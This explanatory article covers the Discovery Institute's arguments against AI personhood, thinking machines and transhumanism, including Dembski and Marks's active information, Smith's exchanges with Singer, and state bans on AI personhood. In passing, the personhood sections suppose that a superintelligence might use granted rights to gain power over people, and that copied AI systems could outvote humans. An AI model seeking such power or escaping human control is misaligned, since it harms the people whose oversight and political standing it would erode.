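# The Discovery Institute's case against transhumanism, AI personhood and thinking machines

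## The institute, its two centers and the idea that joins them

The Discovery Institute is a conservative think tank in Seattle, best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that features of living things show the work of a designing mind. The scientific community rejects this claim. Two of the institute's programs deal with technology and human nature. The Center on Human Exceptionalism, led by the lawyer and writer Wesley J. Smith, argues that only humans can be persons with rights and opposes transhumanism, the movement to use technology to extend human life and abilities beyond current biological limits. The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, led by the engineer Robert J. Marks, argues that machines will never understand, create or feel.

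### The Discovery Institute

Bruce Chapman and George Gilder founded the institute in 1990 as a branch of the Hudson Institute, an Indianapolis think tank, and it became independent a year later. Seattle Weekly's *The New Creationists* described Chapman as a onetime assistant to Ronald Reagan and Gilder as a "politico-turned-futurist". According to the Discovery Institute's *The "Wedge Document"*, the early program covered transportation, regional policy, economics and the environment. The institute added biology in 1996 with the Center for the Renewal of Science and Culture (now the Center for Science and Culture). Eugenie Scott reported in the National Center for Science Education's *Anti-evolutionists Form, Fund Think Tank* (1997) that two private foundations gave nearly a million dollars to start the center. Its first research fellows included William Dembski, a mathematician whose later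 work with Marks connects the institute's biology to its views on AI.

A fundraising proposal from the new center appeared on the internet in 1999. It soon became known as the Wedge Document, and it set two governing goals: to defeat "scientific materialism", the view that reality consists only of matter and energy, and to replace materialistic explanations with an understanding of nature and humans as God's creation. Critics read it as a plan to impose religion on science. The Discovery Institute responded by publishing the full text with a commentary. The institute argued that its fellows' case for design starts from biological evidence, even if the conclusion favors theism, and that the motives behind an argument don't affect whether it is sound.

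The point about motives is fair, but the scientific objection concerns method and results. Scott argued that science looks for natural causes because supernatural ones have led to no further understanding, and that intelligent design had influenced neither evolutionary biology nor any other mainstream science. In December 2005 a federal judge, John E. Jones III, ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* that intelligent design is not science and has not shed its creationist origins. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and most other scientific organizations hold that there is no scientific controversy over evolution for schools to teach.

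Despite this, the institute's revenue more than doubled from $5.6 million in 2017 to $11.8 million in 2024, the latest year available, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Discovery Institute* profile. Contributions made up 94% of the 2024 revenue, and expenses that year were $13.2 million. The institute does not disclose its donors, according to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, but foundations must report their grants. Grantable's *Discovery Institute* profile uses those reports to list $23.9 million from 71 grantmakers between 2020 and 2025. Donors Trust, a fund through which people can give anonymously, gave the most, at $10.1 million. These sums support the whole institute, which also campaigns on school choice, poverty and homelessness. Chapman remains chairman. Steven Buri has been president since December 2011, according to Humanize's *Steven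 J. Buri on the Pro-Human Mission of Discovery Institute*.

### Smith and the Center on Human Exceptionalism

Smith left legal practice in 1985 to write and campaign, and became known for opposing assisted suicide. He was a senior fellow of the institute by August 2007, when he gave a lecture on bioethics and animal liberation as threats to human exceptionalism; TVW's *Discovery Institute* (2007) lists the event. By the end of 2011 he was co-director of the center. In *Human Exceptionalist Released for December*, Smith (2011) presented the second issue of the center's monthly newsletter. He now chairs the center.

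His introduction to the newsletter's first issue, which he reprinted in First Things' *Introducing The Human Exceptionalist*, shows why he thought such a center necessary. He named bioethics, radical environmentalism, neo-Darwinism, scientific materialism, animal rights and transhumanism as movements that look unrelated but share the belief "that being human is morally irrelevant". So transhumanism was one of several opponents from the start, and AI became a regular subject later.

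The center's main outlet is Humanize, a site that Smith launched in February 2020. In his opening post on Humanize (2020), Smith promised a place where he and other contributors would discuss threats to human dignity "in culture, law, and policy". A month earlier, the Discovery Institute (2020) had announced that Tom Shakely, of the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life, was joining the center as a research fellow. Smith also hosts the Humanize podcast, contributes to National Review and has written for years for First Things, a journal of religion and public life.

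Smith uses "human exceptionalism" for two claims. The first is that human moral value is "intrinsic as a matter of objective worth". Everyone has it equally, and nobody has to earn it through talents, traits or characteristics. The second is that "only humans have duties". Smith holds that people must treat one another with respect, protect the vulnerable, care for animals humanely and use the environment responsibly, because only people understand right from wrong. A later wording on Humanize's *Human Exceptionalism* pages calls the two ideas "symbiotically related".

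Equal worth and moral duty have different bases, though. A newborn lacks the capacity for moral understanding, so if worth depended on that capacity, a newborn would have less worth than an adult, which Smith wants to rule out. In his account, worth comes with being human, and moral agency distinguishes humans as a kind.

On Mind Matters, the Bradley Center's site, Smith (2025) called human exceptionalism "the necessary predicate to universal human rights" and traced slavery and genocide to a refusal to see all people as equals.

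### Marks and the Walter Bradley Center

The institute announced its AI program in June 2018 and opened the center in Seattle on July 11. Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI* (2018) addresses whether humans are creatures that bear "evidence of purpose" or "meat-clad robots" produced by chance through unguided evolution. It then discusses whether computers can host minds, whether AI will put many people out of work, and whether it endangers privacy.

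The center's name links it to the older program. Walter Bradley, a materials scientist, co-wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984). Dembski praised the book for laying out the obstacles to life arising from random chemistry. He did so in *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation*, a speech he wrote for the center's launch, which Marks read out in his absence. Dembski asked the center not only to argue that people are not machines, but also to work on education, healthy habits with digital devices, and technology and small businesses for developing countries. He insisted that "we are not Luddites".

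Marks, the director, is a senior figure in the field he criticizes. He is Distinguished Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Baylor University, a Baptist university in Texas, and co-wrote a textbook on training neural networks. The Walter Bradley Center's *About the Center* credits him with more than 400 publications. AI and Faith's *Talking with Robert Marks* lists him as a former editor-in-chief of the *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*, a leading engineering journal, and as editor-in-chief of *BIO-Complexity*, a journal for research on intelligent design.

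Mind Matters is the center's publication for general readers. Marks hosts its podcast and the science journalist Denyse O'Leary edits its articles, according to Mind Matters' *About*. Discovery Institute Press publishes longer works, including Marks's *Non-Computable You*, his main statement of what machines cannot do. The two centers share contributors and vocabulary. Smith writes for Mind Matters, and Marks has been a guest on Humanize three times. The Walter Bradley Center describes its mission as studying AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism".

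### Why an intelligent-design institute works on AI

Both programs hold that mind does not arise from matter or mechanism alone. DeSmog's *Discovery Institute (D.I.)* profile quotes the institute's stated philosophy: "Mind, not matter, is the source and crown of creation". If that is right, Darwinian biology and strong AI (the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind) are both wrong, because each explains intelligence as the product of parts that have none. The institute drew this connection long before the Bradley Center existed. Its commentary on the Wedge Document listed strong AI and behaviorism among the theories its fellows were working to refute, and rejected AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's claim that people are "computers made of meat".

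In a lecture description, Marks (2026) still argues that the mind is more than the brain, citing neuroscience, abstract thought and near-death experiences as evidence. Smith's side shares this conviction. Humanize objects that the biologist Robert Sapolsky, by denying free will, makes people "merely robotic biological machines".

Smith's definition of human exceptionalism, however, contains no theory of how minds arise. Someone who thinks brains produce minds by ordinary physical means could still believe that every human has equal worth. The shared opposition to materialism explains why one institute houses both centers, but it does not make Smith's ethics depend on intelligent design.

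Marks's program is more closely tied to it, through a piece of mathematics that he and Dembski developed together.

### Active information

Dembski and Marks treat problem-solving as a search. There is a space of possible solutions, a small target somewhere inside it, and a procedure that hunts for the target. Let *p* be the chance that a blind search succeeds, meaning one that picks at random, and let *q* be the chance that an assisted search succeeds. The difficulty of the blind search, in bits, is log2(1/*p*). The difficulty that remains with assistance is log2(1/*q*). Active information is the difference between them:

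log2(1/*p*) − log2(1/*q*) = log2(*q*/*p*)

Suppose a prize lies in one of 1,024 boxes and a player may open only one. Then *p* is 1/1024, a difficulty of 10 bits. If a hint narrows the choice to four boxes, *q* is 1/4 and 2 bits of difficulty remain, so the hint supplies log2(256), or 8 bits. *The Famine of Forte* (2016), a later paper that uses the measure, describes a better search more generally as equivalent to a random pick from a smaller space.

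The argument for design also needs a claim about how rare good searches are. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, state that any search algorithm performs, on average, no better than random search unless it uses information about the target or the structure of the search space. They build on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that no algorithm beats another when results are averaged over all possible problems. According to *The Famine of Forte*, at most a fraction 2^−b of possible search strategies can supply *b* bits or more.

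For the boxes, that means at most one strategy in 256 supplies 8 bits. If all strategies together average the blind rate of 1/1024, and a fraction *f* of them succeed at a rate of 1/4 or more, those alone contribute at least *f*/4 to the average. So *f*/4 cannot exceed 1/1024, and *f* cannot exceed 1/256. Picking a strategy blindly in the hope of a good one is therefore no easier than the original problem.

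Dembski (2006), in *The Conservation of Information*, wrote that effective searches "do not magically materialize" and that finding one takes a further search. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, extended the accounting to this further search. Applied to biology, the argument is that evolution has reached targets, such as working proteins, that are far too rare for blind search, so it must be an assisted search, and the assistance must have a source. Salvo's *Immaterial Evidence* summarizes Dembski's position as being that natural causes can pass information along but cannot originate it. The argument concludes that the source must be a mind. Dembski continues to make this case in ID The Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), an episode of the institute's podcast that presents the law as a test for theories of how life began.

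Critics answer that a structured environment can supply the bits. In an example with ten on-off switches instead of boxes, there are still 1,024 settings, but an animal survives slightly better for each switch that suits its climate. A search can start from any setting, flip each switch in turn, and undo the flips that hurt. It always finds the best setting after testing at most 11, whereas 11 different blind guesses would include it about one time in 93. The gain of about 6.5 bits came from the climate, and nobody chose the target. Mutation and selection are less orderly, but they also exploit small improvements that add up.

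Dembski and Marks's own theorem is consistent with this reply, since it exempts searches that use the structure of the search space. They can then only ask where the structure came from. That is a reasonable question, but it is about why nature has regular laws, and no longer about biology. Under those laws, small changes to an organism tend to have small effects. The 1-in-256 figure cannot answer that question, because it counts every conceivable strategy as equally likely, and nothing in the mathematics shows that nature's processes were selected at random from those strategies.

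Some critics object to the measures themselves. Dembski had earlier defined the information in an event as the negative logarithm of its probability, so that the least likely outcomes carry the most. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) points out that the usual mathematical convention is the opposite, in that a highly ordered object has a short description and therefore contains little information. The paper argues that Andrei Kolmogorov's existing measure of non-randomness works better and makes Dembski's conservation law unnecessary. In *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, an essay on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, Erik (2007) noted that Dembski's earlier terms are all logarithms of special probabilities. Active information is too, and a ratio of probabilities shows how much a search improved but not what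 improved it. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) develops statistical tests for such an improvement, but a physical regularity could pass them as easily as a designer could.

In the launch speech, Dembski applied the same mathematics to AI. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence would need a "master algorithm" that could choose the right method for any problem it met. The no-free-lunch and conservation results imply that every algorithm must be fitted to particular problems, so a universal problem solver cannot exist. As evidence, he pointed out that the AI of 2018 consisted of separate programs for narrow tasks such as chess and Go, but general-purpose models have since made that observation out of date. The theoretical step has the same gap as the biological one. The theorems average over all possible problems, including those with no pattern,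 and a machine could fail at patternless problems and still match people at everything people can do. Dembski replies that "what algorithms can't do, humans can". He supports this exemption with a passage from Descartes, who called intelligence "a universal instrument", but nothing in the theorems themselves justifies it.

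## Why Smith says no machine can be a person

Smith rejects both moral and legal personhood for machines, but most of his argument concerns the moral kind. A moral person is a being whose own interests or dignity give it rights that others must respect. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the standard theory, under which legal personhood requires nothing more, so companies, ships and municipalities qualify. A legislature can let a company own property without anyone believing that the company has feelings.

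### Smith's argument

Smith makes this case most fully in First Things' *AI Machines*, which he subtitled "Things Not Persons". It probably dates from spring 2015, because it responds to a "recent" article by the academic Hutan Ashrafian, who wanted a charter of rights for intelligent machines, and Scientific American published Ashrafian's case in *Intelligent Robots Must Uphold Human Rights* on March 30, 2015.

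Smith begins by arguing that a machine is inanimate, so people could damage it but could no more harm it than they could harm a toaster. A broken toaster is a loss to its owner, but the toaster is no worse off. Smith extends this argument to machines built with human cells or DNA, which "would never be integrated biological beings".

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle which side a future machine would fall on. If anything alive can be harmed, then a gardener harms a weed by pulling it up, yet Smith gives plants no rights. If harm requires the capacity to feel, the argument also needs the premise that no machine could ever feel, which Smith supplies. He writes that human thought arises from reason, emotion, memory, unconscious motivation and body chemistry acting together, and that a machine could only "mimic sentience". He says it would be "just hyper-calculating" even with unlimited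 processing power.

Smith also says that humans are "moral beings by nature" and have free will. He argues that robots would be "unthinking slaves to their algorithms", and that any morality they showed would come from their programmers.

Yet Smith bases worth on being human, not on such capacities, and he puts humans at the top of "a proper hierarchy of moral worth". He complains that his opponents look for human-like capacities in animals and computers to "bootstrap" them into equality with people.

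Smith's "bottom line" in National Review's *Machines Always Things, Never "Persons"* is that if people accepted machines as persons, human value "would cease to be seen as intrinsic or unique". Processing capacity would become the measure of worth, and the people with the least of it would lose their standing first. Smith adds that some intellectuals who favor machine persons also "advocate depersonalizing some human beings".

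Smith's prediction about attitudes doesn't follow from every way of extending personhood. Suppose a country recognized every human being as a person, and also any machine that could suffer. Newborns and dementia patients would lose nothing under that rule, because the capacity to suffer would be an extra way to qualify, not a requirement. Smith's fear applies to theories that make capacities the only way to qualify, and his main opponent holds such a theory.

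### The exchange with Singer and Sagan

Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher at Princeton, and Agata Sagan, an independent researcher in Warsaw, published "When Robots Have Feelings" in the Guardian in December 2009. The Taipei Times (2009) also ran it on December 25. They suggested that people were more likely to harm robots than to be harmed by them. Robots are property today, they wrote, but one might become complex enough to have feelings. "Isn't the human brain just a very complex machine?" they asked. Because of how people treat animals, they had no confidence that people would recognize a sentient robot as anything more than property.

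Singer and Sagan also proposed a way to tell whether a robot was conscious. There would be good reason to believe it was if its designers had given it human-like capacities "that might incidentally give rise to consciousness", but no reason if they had written code that only produced the appearance of consciousness.

Smith answered in First Things with *Robots Will Never be People and Should Never Have Rights*. He called the idea of conscious robots "fanciful" and the comparison of brains with machines reductionist, because people are alive and robots would not be. He agreed that animals have intrinsic value and can feel pain, which he said is why animal welfare laws exist, but denied that the same could ever be true of robots. He took the habit of looking for human-like traits in other things as proof that "humans are the lodestar for moral worth".

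Singer and Sagan replied in "No Rights for Robots? Never?", in the June/July 2010 issue of the humanist magazine Free Inquiry. Smith quotes their reply at length in *Singer Versus Smith on "Robot Rights" and Human Exceptionalism*. They asked how he could know that robots will never be conscious. They said he had not explained what separates living things from non-living ones, and that scientists had already made the basic components of living matter. They also argued that being alive was not enough to make humans exceptional. They suspected that his confidence rested on a religious premise. If God gave people souls, they wrote, people might be more than complex machines. But if life began with chance interactions of molecules and then evolved, they found it "hard to see why" no machine could, in principle, have consciousness or free will.

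In his rejoinder, Smith called the point about living matter a deflection, since the original column was about intelligent machines, not engineered organisms. He wrote that he had never brought up religion and thought it "irrelevant to the question at hand". He also rejected his opponents' appeal to evolution, because engineers would design these robots, most likely to imitate consciousness and free will, and anything that looked like thought would be "a direct result of programming". He ended by accusing Singer of wanting to "obliterate universal human rights".

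Smith was right to object to the guess about his motives. His first reply doesn't mention God, and an argument doesn't fail because its author is religious. But his point about design weakens his case. In the same rejoinder he wrote that if brains are complex machines, that "implies a designer", or at least a purpose. If a designer could make conscious humans, being designed does not prevent consciousness. Smith would have to show that human engineers in particular cannot produce it, or that their materials cannot support it. He also has more to prove, because he said "never" while Singer and Sagan defended only a possibility.

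About five years later, in the First Things essay on AI machines, Smith brought in religion himself. He conceded that the soul's existence is "a contentious issue" and wrote that, whether or not humans have one, a manufactured machine surely would not. He offered this as an addition to the argument, so it doesn't contradict his earlier statement outright. But a soul would help his theory, as some test cases show.

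### A newborn, a chimpanzee and a robot in pain

Singer uses the word "speciesism" for giving human interests more weight merely because they are human, and he compares it to racism. He holds that equal suffering counts equally, no matter who feels it. He reserves the term "person" for beings with certain mental capacities, such as awareness of themselves as existing over time. Smith writes on Humanize's *artificial intelligence* page that, under this view, infants and people with profound cognitive disabilities are not persons, while some animals are. The table applies both views to three beings, the third of which is hypothetical.

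| Being | Smith: worth comes with being human | Singer: suffering and mental capacities count |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Worth equal to any adult's | Its pain counts fully, but it is not yet a person |
| Chimpanzee | No rights, though humans owe it humane treatment | Its pain counts fully, and it may be a person |
| Robot that feels pain | Not a person, whatever it feels | Its pain counts fully, and it is a person if it is also self-aware |

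Newborns are the hardest case for Singer. Most people are more certain that a baby has full moral worth than of any theory about capacities, and Smith's view fits that belief.

A robot that could suffer is a harder case for Smith, though he denies that one could exist. He defends animal welfare laws because animals can suffer, and he gives no reason why suffering should matter in a chimpanzee but not in a machine. His reasoning therefore implies that people would owe such a robot humane treatment if it existed. It could be a victim of cruelty without being a person, which is roughly the status Smith gives animals.

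Newborns raise a difficulty for Smith too, because they lack the moral understanding whose absence is supposed to exclude machines. His phrase "moral beings by nature" suggests he would answer that a newborn belongs to a kind of being that normally grows into moral agency, and shares the worth of that kind. The legal scholar Richard Cupp defends a similar view of legal personhood, on which humans who cannot take part in a social contract are persons because of their "kind". Liebman objects that the capacities then no longer explain who counts as a person, and the definition becomes a list of who belongs.

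The appeal to kinds is coherent, but Smith has to choose what makes the human kind special. If humans are special because they normally develop moral agency, then a line of machines that normally developed it would qualify too, and he can exclude them only by proving that no machine ever could. If humans are special simply because they are human, machines are excluded whatever they can do, but free will and moral understanding become irrelevant, and Smith needs some other reason why being human matters so much. A soul that every human has from the start, and no machine could have, would be such a reason. Without it, Smith is assuming that humans have equal and exclusive worth. This doesn't refute him, since Singer also starts from an assumption, that equal suffering matters equally, but it means that Smith's remarks about programming and free will cannot prove his central claim.

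Philosophers have begun to ask whether AI systems could have the capacities that Smith considers uniquely human. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that the political philosopher John Rawls's two "moral powers" matter about as much for personhood as sentience does. These powers are a sense of justice and the ability to form and revise an idea of a good life. The paper recommends that researchers measure how close AI systems come to having them. Smith would describe any moral powers they found as programmed morality.

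### Istvan's wager and Anthropic's Claude

*Robots Should Not Have "Rights"* is Smith's response to a different case for robot rights, which the transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan made in Newsweek. Istvan adapts Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet. He argues that people should prepare to give robots rights once robots begin to rival our intelligence, because a future superintelligence might reward the humans who had treated AI kindly and punish those who had not.

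Smith objected to comparing robots to the women and racial minorities who were once denied equality. He wrote that those denials were wrong because they treated "inherent equals" as unequal. This doesn't answer Istvan's argument, because Istvan sets such comparisons aside and says that his own reason has nothing to do with whether robots deserve rights. The wager's weakness is instead that it assumes a superintelligence would be grateful for rights. It might have no such motive, or might use the rights to gain power over the people who granted them. Even if the wager were a good bet, it would not be evidence that a machine is a moral person.

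In a 2026 Humanize article on Claude, Smith accused its maker, Anthropic, which takes the question of moral status seriously, of anthropomorphizing a computer program, apparently to convince people that such programs are, or can become, conscious persons. He cited a New York Times report on a meeting between religious leaders and Christopher Olah, who leads the Anthropic team that studies why its AI models act as they do. One guest, Rabbi Navon, concluded that Olah and his colleagues were "relating to it like a conscious being".

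Anthropic claims less than that in its own documents. Its "constitution" for Claude, which it uses in training, describes the model's moral status as "deeply uncertain" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Since November 12, 2026, its usage policy has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Claude. The company says this covers only extreme cases with no discernible purpose, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or testing (Elgan, *Is AI conscious?*, 2026). In April, its researchers described emotion-like representations inside the model that influence its behavior, but cautioned that the finding doesn't show whether language models feel anything.

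Anthropic does not claim that Claude is conscious or a person. The company's methods better support Smith's charge of anthropomorphism. It wrote Claude's constitution primarily for Claude to read, and America's *Is a chatbot a tool or a person?* describes this style of engineering as involving "a presumption of personhood".

Language models also don't fit the debate of 2009 and 2010 well. Singer and Sagan wanted to know whether designers had written code to fake consciousness, and Smith expected programmers to install any apparent feelings. Engineers instead train a model on vast amounts of human writing, and it learns how people talk about feelings without anyone scripting it. Such talk is weak evidence of real feeling, since a model would produce it whether or not it felt anything, but looking at the designers' intentions no longer answers the question either.

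Smith found support in a Nature article by three academics, which he praised as "commonsense commentary". Its title, "Three Reasons Why AI Is Not Conscious and Perhaps Never Will Be", makes a more cautious claim than his. Other scientists defend something close to his claim that being alive matters. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, but his argument doesn't rely on a soul or special human worth.

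The experts disagree, however. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls it a mainstream view among leading experts that AI has a substantial chance of becoming conscious in the near term. He also lists Seth and several others who consider conscious AI distant or impossible. In a survey of 582 AI researchers cited by The Regulatory Review, the median estimate of the chance that AI will have some kind of inner experience within ten years was 25 to 30 percent. This gives little support to Smith's certainty that machines won't be conscious, though it is also well short of a consensus that they will be.

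### Other arguments against AI personhood

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reject AI personhood without Smith's certainty, leaving open whether machines could be conscious. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They distinguish "natural" personhood, which a being deserves because of what it is, from the "juristic" personhood that companies have for practical reasons.

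For natural personhood, they require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes experiences that feel good or bad. They argue that the architecture of current AI systems makes any consciousness unlikely, and that if it did exist it would be the wrong kind, partly because these systems operate more like swarms than like single individuals. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, writes that ruling out AI personhood merely because of "silicon" would be inappropriate. A different kind of machine could therefore meet their standard, whereas no machine could meet Smith's.

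They argue against juristic personhood because rights protect their holders from control, so giving rights to AI systems means giving up some control over them. An AI can also be copied, and if each copy had a vote, the copies would soon outnumber human voters. The voting argument is a stronger version of Smith's warning that new rights for non-humans would lower the standing of humans, as inflation lowers the value of money. It is stronger because additional votes reduce the influence of existing ones, whereas one being's dignity doesn't shrink because another being has some.

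Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that US law could recognize an AI as a natural person and still require an off-switch, because courts already balance one party's rights against another's safety. The switch would suspend the system and save its state, so it could be restarted after a safety review. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Their proposal answers the fear that rights would make shutdown illegal, but it doesn't address the problem of copied voters.

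Another secular argument comes from the political left. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Pasquale, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk (2024) compare robot rights to corporate rights, which they consider a way for capital to weaken workers, consumers and voters. They warn that robot rights could shield the companies behind harmful AI from legal accountability.

### State laws against AI personhood

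Several US states have acted on the legal question, starting with Idaho. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". Utah followed with Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which also lists land, weather and astronomical objects. Both states still recognize companies as legal persons.

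By June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted measures denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March. The count includes North Dakota, but Liebman found that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill and kept only a general definition of "person".

Smith has backed such laws. In Mind Matters' *Utah Goes Up Against "Nature Rights"* (2024), he praised Utah's statute after it passed and called on Congress and the remaining states to pass similar ones. He was mainly concerned with rights for rivers and other parts of nature, and he quoted the AI provision without discussing it.

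Smith and the Discovery Institute have no documented role in passing the Idaho or Utah law. Liebman reconstructs the hearings on both laws without mentioning Smith or the institute. Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her, and Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, credited a constituent. The supporters' reasoning nonetheless resembles Smith's. Nichols told senators that giving other entities equal rights was "devaluing our rights", and a Utah supporter defended the bill as a guardrail for human uniqueness.

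Some of the measures do more than deny legal status. Ohio's bill declares that no AI system shall be considered conscious, and its sponsor justified his confidence by citing "imago dei", the doctrine that humans bear God's image. Oklahoma's sponsor argued more practically that companies should not be able to shift blame for accidents onto their software. That argument would hold even if the software were conscious. Tony Rost, who wrote The Regulatory Review article, accepts the concern about liability but criticizes the lack of an expiry date or scientific review. He suggests that legislators ban AI personhood for ten years and then reconsider.

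Smith's exemption for companies may be harder to defend. When readers ask why a corporation can have rights and a river cannot, he answers in Mind Matters that corporations are associations of humans and need rights to do business. That distinction is reasonable as long as humans run them. But Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. The agent could own property and sign contracts through the company without any state declaring it a person.

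## The case against transhumanism, and what transhumanists answer

Transhumanists want to change human beings themselves, and Smith has opposed them since at least January 2005. That month he reviewed *Citizen Cyborg* by the sociologist James Hughes, then executive director of the World Transhumanist Association. The review is available as the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Book Review Citizen Cyborg by James Hughes* (2005). Smith expects most of the movement's technology to fail. He worries instead about its values, as his article on Zoltan Istvan's presidential campaign shows.

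Istvan first ran for president in 2016 for the Transhumanist Party, promising to end death and touring the country in a bus made to look like a coffin. He received 95 votes, according to Biopolitical Times' *Meet Republican Transhumanist Zoltan Magnificent*. In November 2019, The Washington Times reported that he was running again as a Republican, with the motto "Upgrading America". Smith argued in *A Transhumanist Runs for President*, a February 2020 post about his National Review profile of Istvan, that people should take this seriously because some of the world's richest people, including Elon Musk, fund transhumanist research and advocacy. He doubted that anyone would ever upload a mind to a computer, but he feared the movement's utopianism and thought it "could be the death knell of human freedom".

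### What Smith opposes and what he accepts

Smith objects to some uses of biotechnology, but not to biotechnology as such. In the Intercollegiate Studies Institute's *3 Emerging Fields That Threaten Human Equality*, he approves of treating multiple sclerosis, heart disease and blood cancers with adult stem cells. He objects to testing embryos created by IVF and discarding those with unwanted traits. He also objects to editing embryos with CRISPR, a tool for altering DNA, because later generations would inherit the changes. On Humanize's *Transhumanism* page, he calls cloning people for spare organs "monstrous". In *Do We Have the Will or Desire to Prevent Biotechnological Anarchy*, Smith (2026) proposed regulating CRISPR as governments have regulated atomic energy.

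Some of these objections aren't about enhancement, which means improving healthy people. Parents often have embryos tested to avoid a serious inherited disease, which is a medical aim. Smith objects because the process destroys embryos, which he believes have full human worth. That objection doesn't depend on transhumanism. He objects to brain implants and genes for greater ability because he thinks people should improve themselves through virtue and effort.

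### A religion for materialists

In the 2005 review, Smith called transhumanism a "materialist quasi-religion". He reasons that people who believe only in the physical world despair because they expect death to obliterate them. Transhumanism, in his account, offers them hope that technology will do what God no longer can.

In *The Materialists' Rapture*, Smith compared the Rapture, in which some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven, with the Singularity, a predicted point at which technological progress becomes unstoppable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the Singularity to bring human immortality by 2045. Smith wrote that both events come at a specific moment, defeat death, end suffering and provide new bodies. Smith (2015) was harsher in *Even Materialists Crave Religion*, calling transhumanism "a wail of despair in the night".

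Lincoln Cannon, who helped found the Christian Transhumanist Association, has answered Smith by name for years. In *The Impossibility of Christian Transhumanism*, published in First Things, Smith argued that nobody can consistently be both a Christian and a transhumanist, because transhumanism is materialistic and rejects sin, forgiveness and eternal salvation. In *Wesley Smith Still Lies About Transhumanism*, Cannon (2022) agreed that transhumanism is materialistic but said that many Christians are materialists too. He wrote that faith in God is a separate question, and that he and many other transhumanists don't expect a Singularity. Cannon accuses Smith of lying, but they mostly dispute what counts as Christianity, and people can honestly disagree about that.

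Cannon's faith shows that transhumanism need not replace religion. The comparison fits other transhumanists better. In the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism* (2022), the anthropologist Farman describes a belief within the movement that intelligence is unfolding throughout the universe toward an ultimate purpose. Istvan, in Cato Unbound's *Becoming Transhuman* (2018), encourages people to become "technological gods".

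Still, the comparison explains why the movement attracts people but doesn't show whether its predictions are true. A cancer drug also gives hope to people who fear death. In Humanize's *Why Transhumanism Is Unrealistic and Immoral* (2024), Smith accepts that the predictions need physical evidence. He argues that even steel machines wear out, and that the body's systems are too complex and interconnected for anyone to replace parts "like lightbulbs". That is a good reason to doubt that immortality is near, but it doesn't show that research can never greatly extend life.

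Smith also complains, in Religion & Liberty's *Transhumanism*, that the movement values intelligence above love. The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People* offers a general, secular reply that enhancement will help people become more virtuous. This is also a prediction, and greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make people kinder.

### The debate with Kurzweil

Before Smith's review, the Discovery Institute's press had published *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong A.I.*, a collection of critiques with Kurzweil's responses, edited by Jay Richards, a senior fellow at the institute. The publisher's summary, reprinted in the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *Are We Spiritual Machines*, says that Kurzweil expects people to "download" their minds and "upgrade" their bodies before the 22nd century.

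Kurzweil starts from the fact that the body constantly replaces its matter. Someone remains the same person even after most of their atoms have changed, so Kurzweil concludes that a person must be the pattern and not the material. A pattern can exist in more than one medium, as a song can exist on vinyl or as a computer file. If a computer reproduced the pattern of someone's brain in enough detail, that person would therefore live on in the machine.

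One of the book's contributors, the philosopher John Searle, argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. His replies look fluent, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer likewise manipulates symbols by rules, and that the symbols "have only the meaning we have attached to them".

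In excerpts from his response that Angelica (2001) posted before the book came out, Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would also show that the human brain understands nothing. No single neuron understands Chinese, and neither does any chemical passing between neurons, yet a Chinese speaker does. A whole system could therefore understand something even if none of its parts did.

This reply rebuts the idea that mindless parts can never make up a mind, but it doesn't prove that a program is the kind of whole that has one. Searle thought that brains produce understanding through their biology and that a simulation of a brain need not produce it, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

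The institute's William Dembski had a more sweeping objection. In *The Primacy of the First Person*, he describes his chapter as a critique of materialist accounts of the mind. In Evangelicals Now's *Creation questions* (2003), he called uploading "a pipe dream" and said there was no evidence that consciousness had anything to do with computation. Someone who shares Dembski's view could accept Kurzweil's comparison and conclude that the brain alone doesn't understand either.

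Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was uploaded. Suppose a scanner copied a woman's brain without harming her. She and the copy would have the same memories, but they would be two people, and if she died the next day, the copy's survival would not undo her death. Smith raises this objection, writing that the uploaded subject "would still be dead". He adds that an upload would leave out the body, which shapes emotions and thought. A believer in patterns can reply that what matters is that someone with her memories and character continues to exist. Smith quotes Kurzweil making a similar argument about a planned computer replica of his late father. Kurzweil grants that, philosophically, one could say the replica is not his father, but he thinks it would resemble the man he knew more closely than his father would if he were alive today.

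### Utopia, coercion and eugenics

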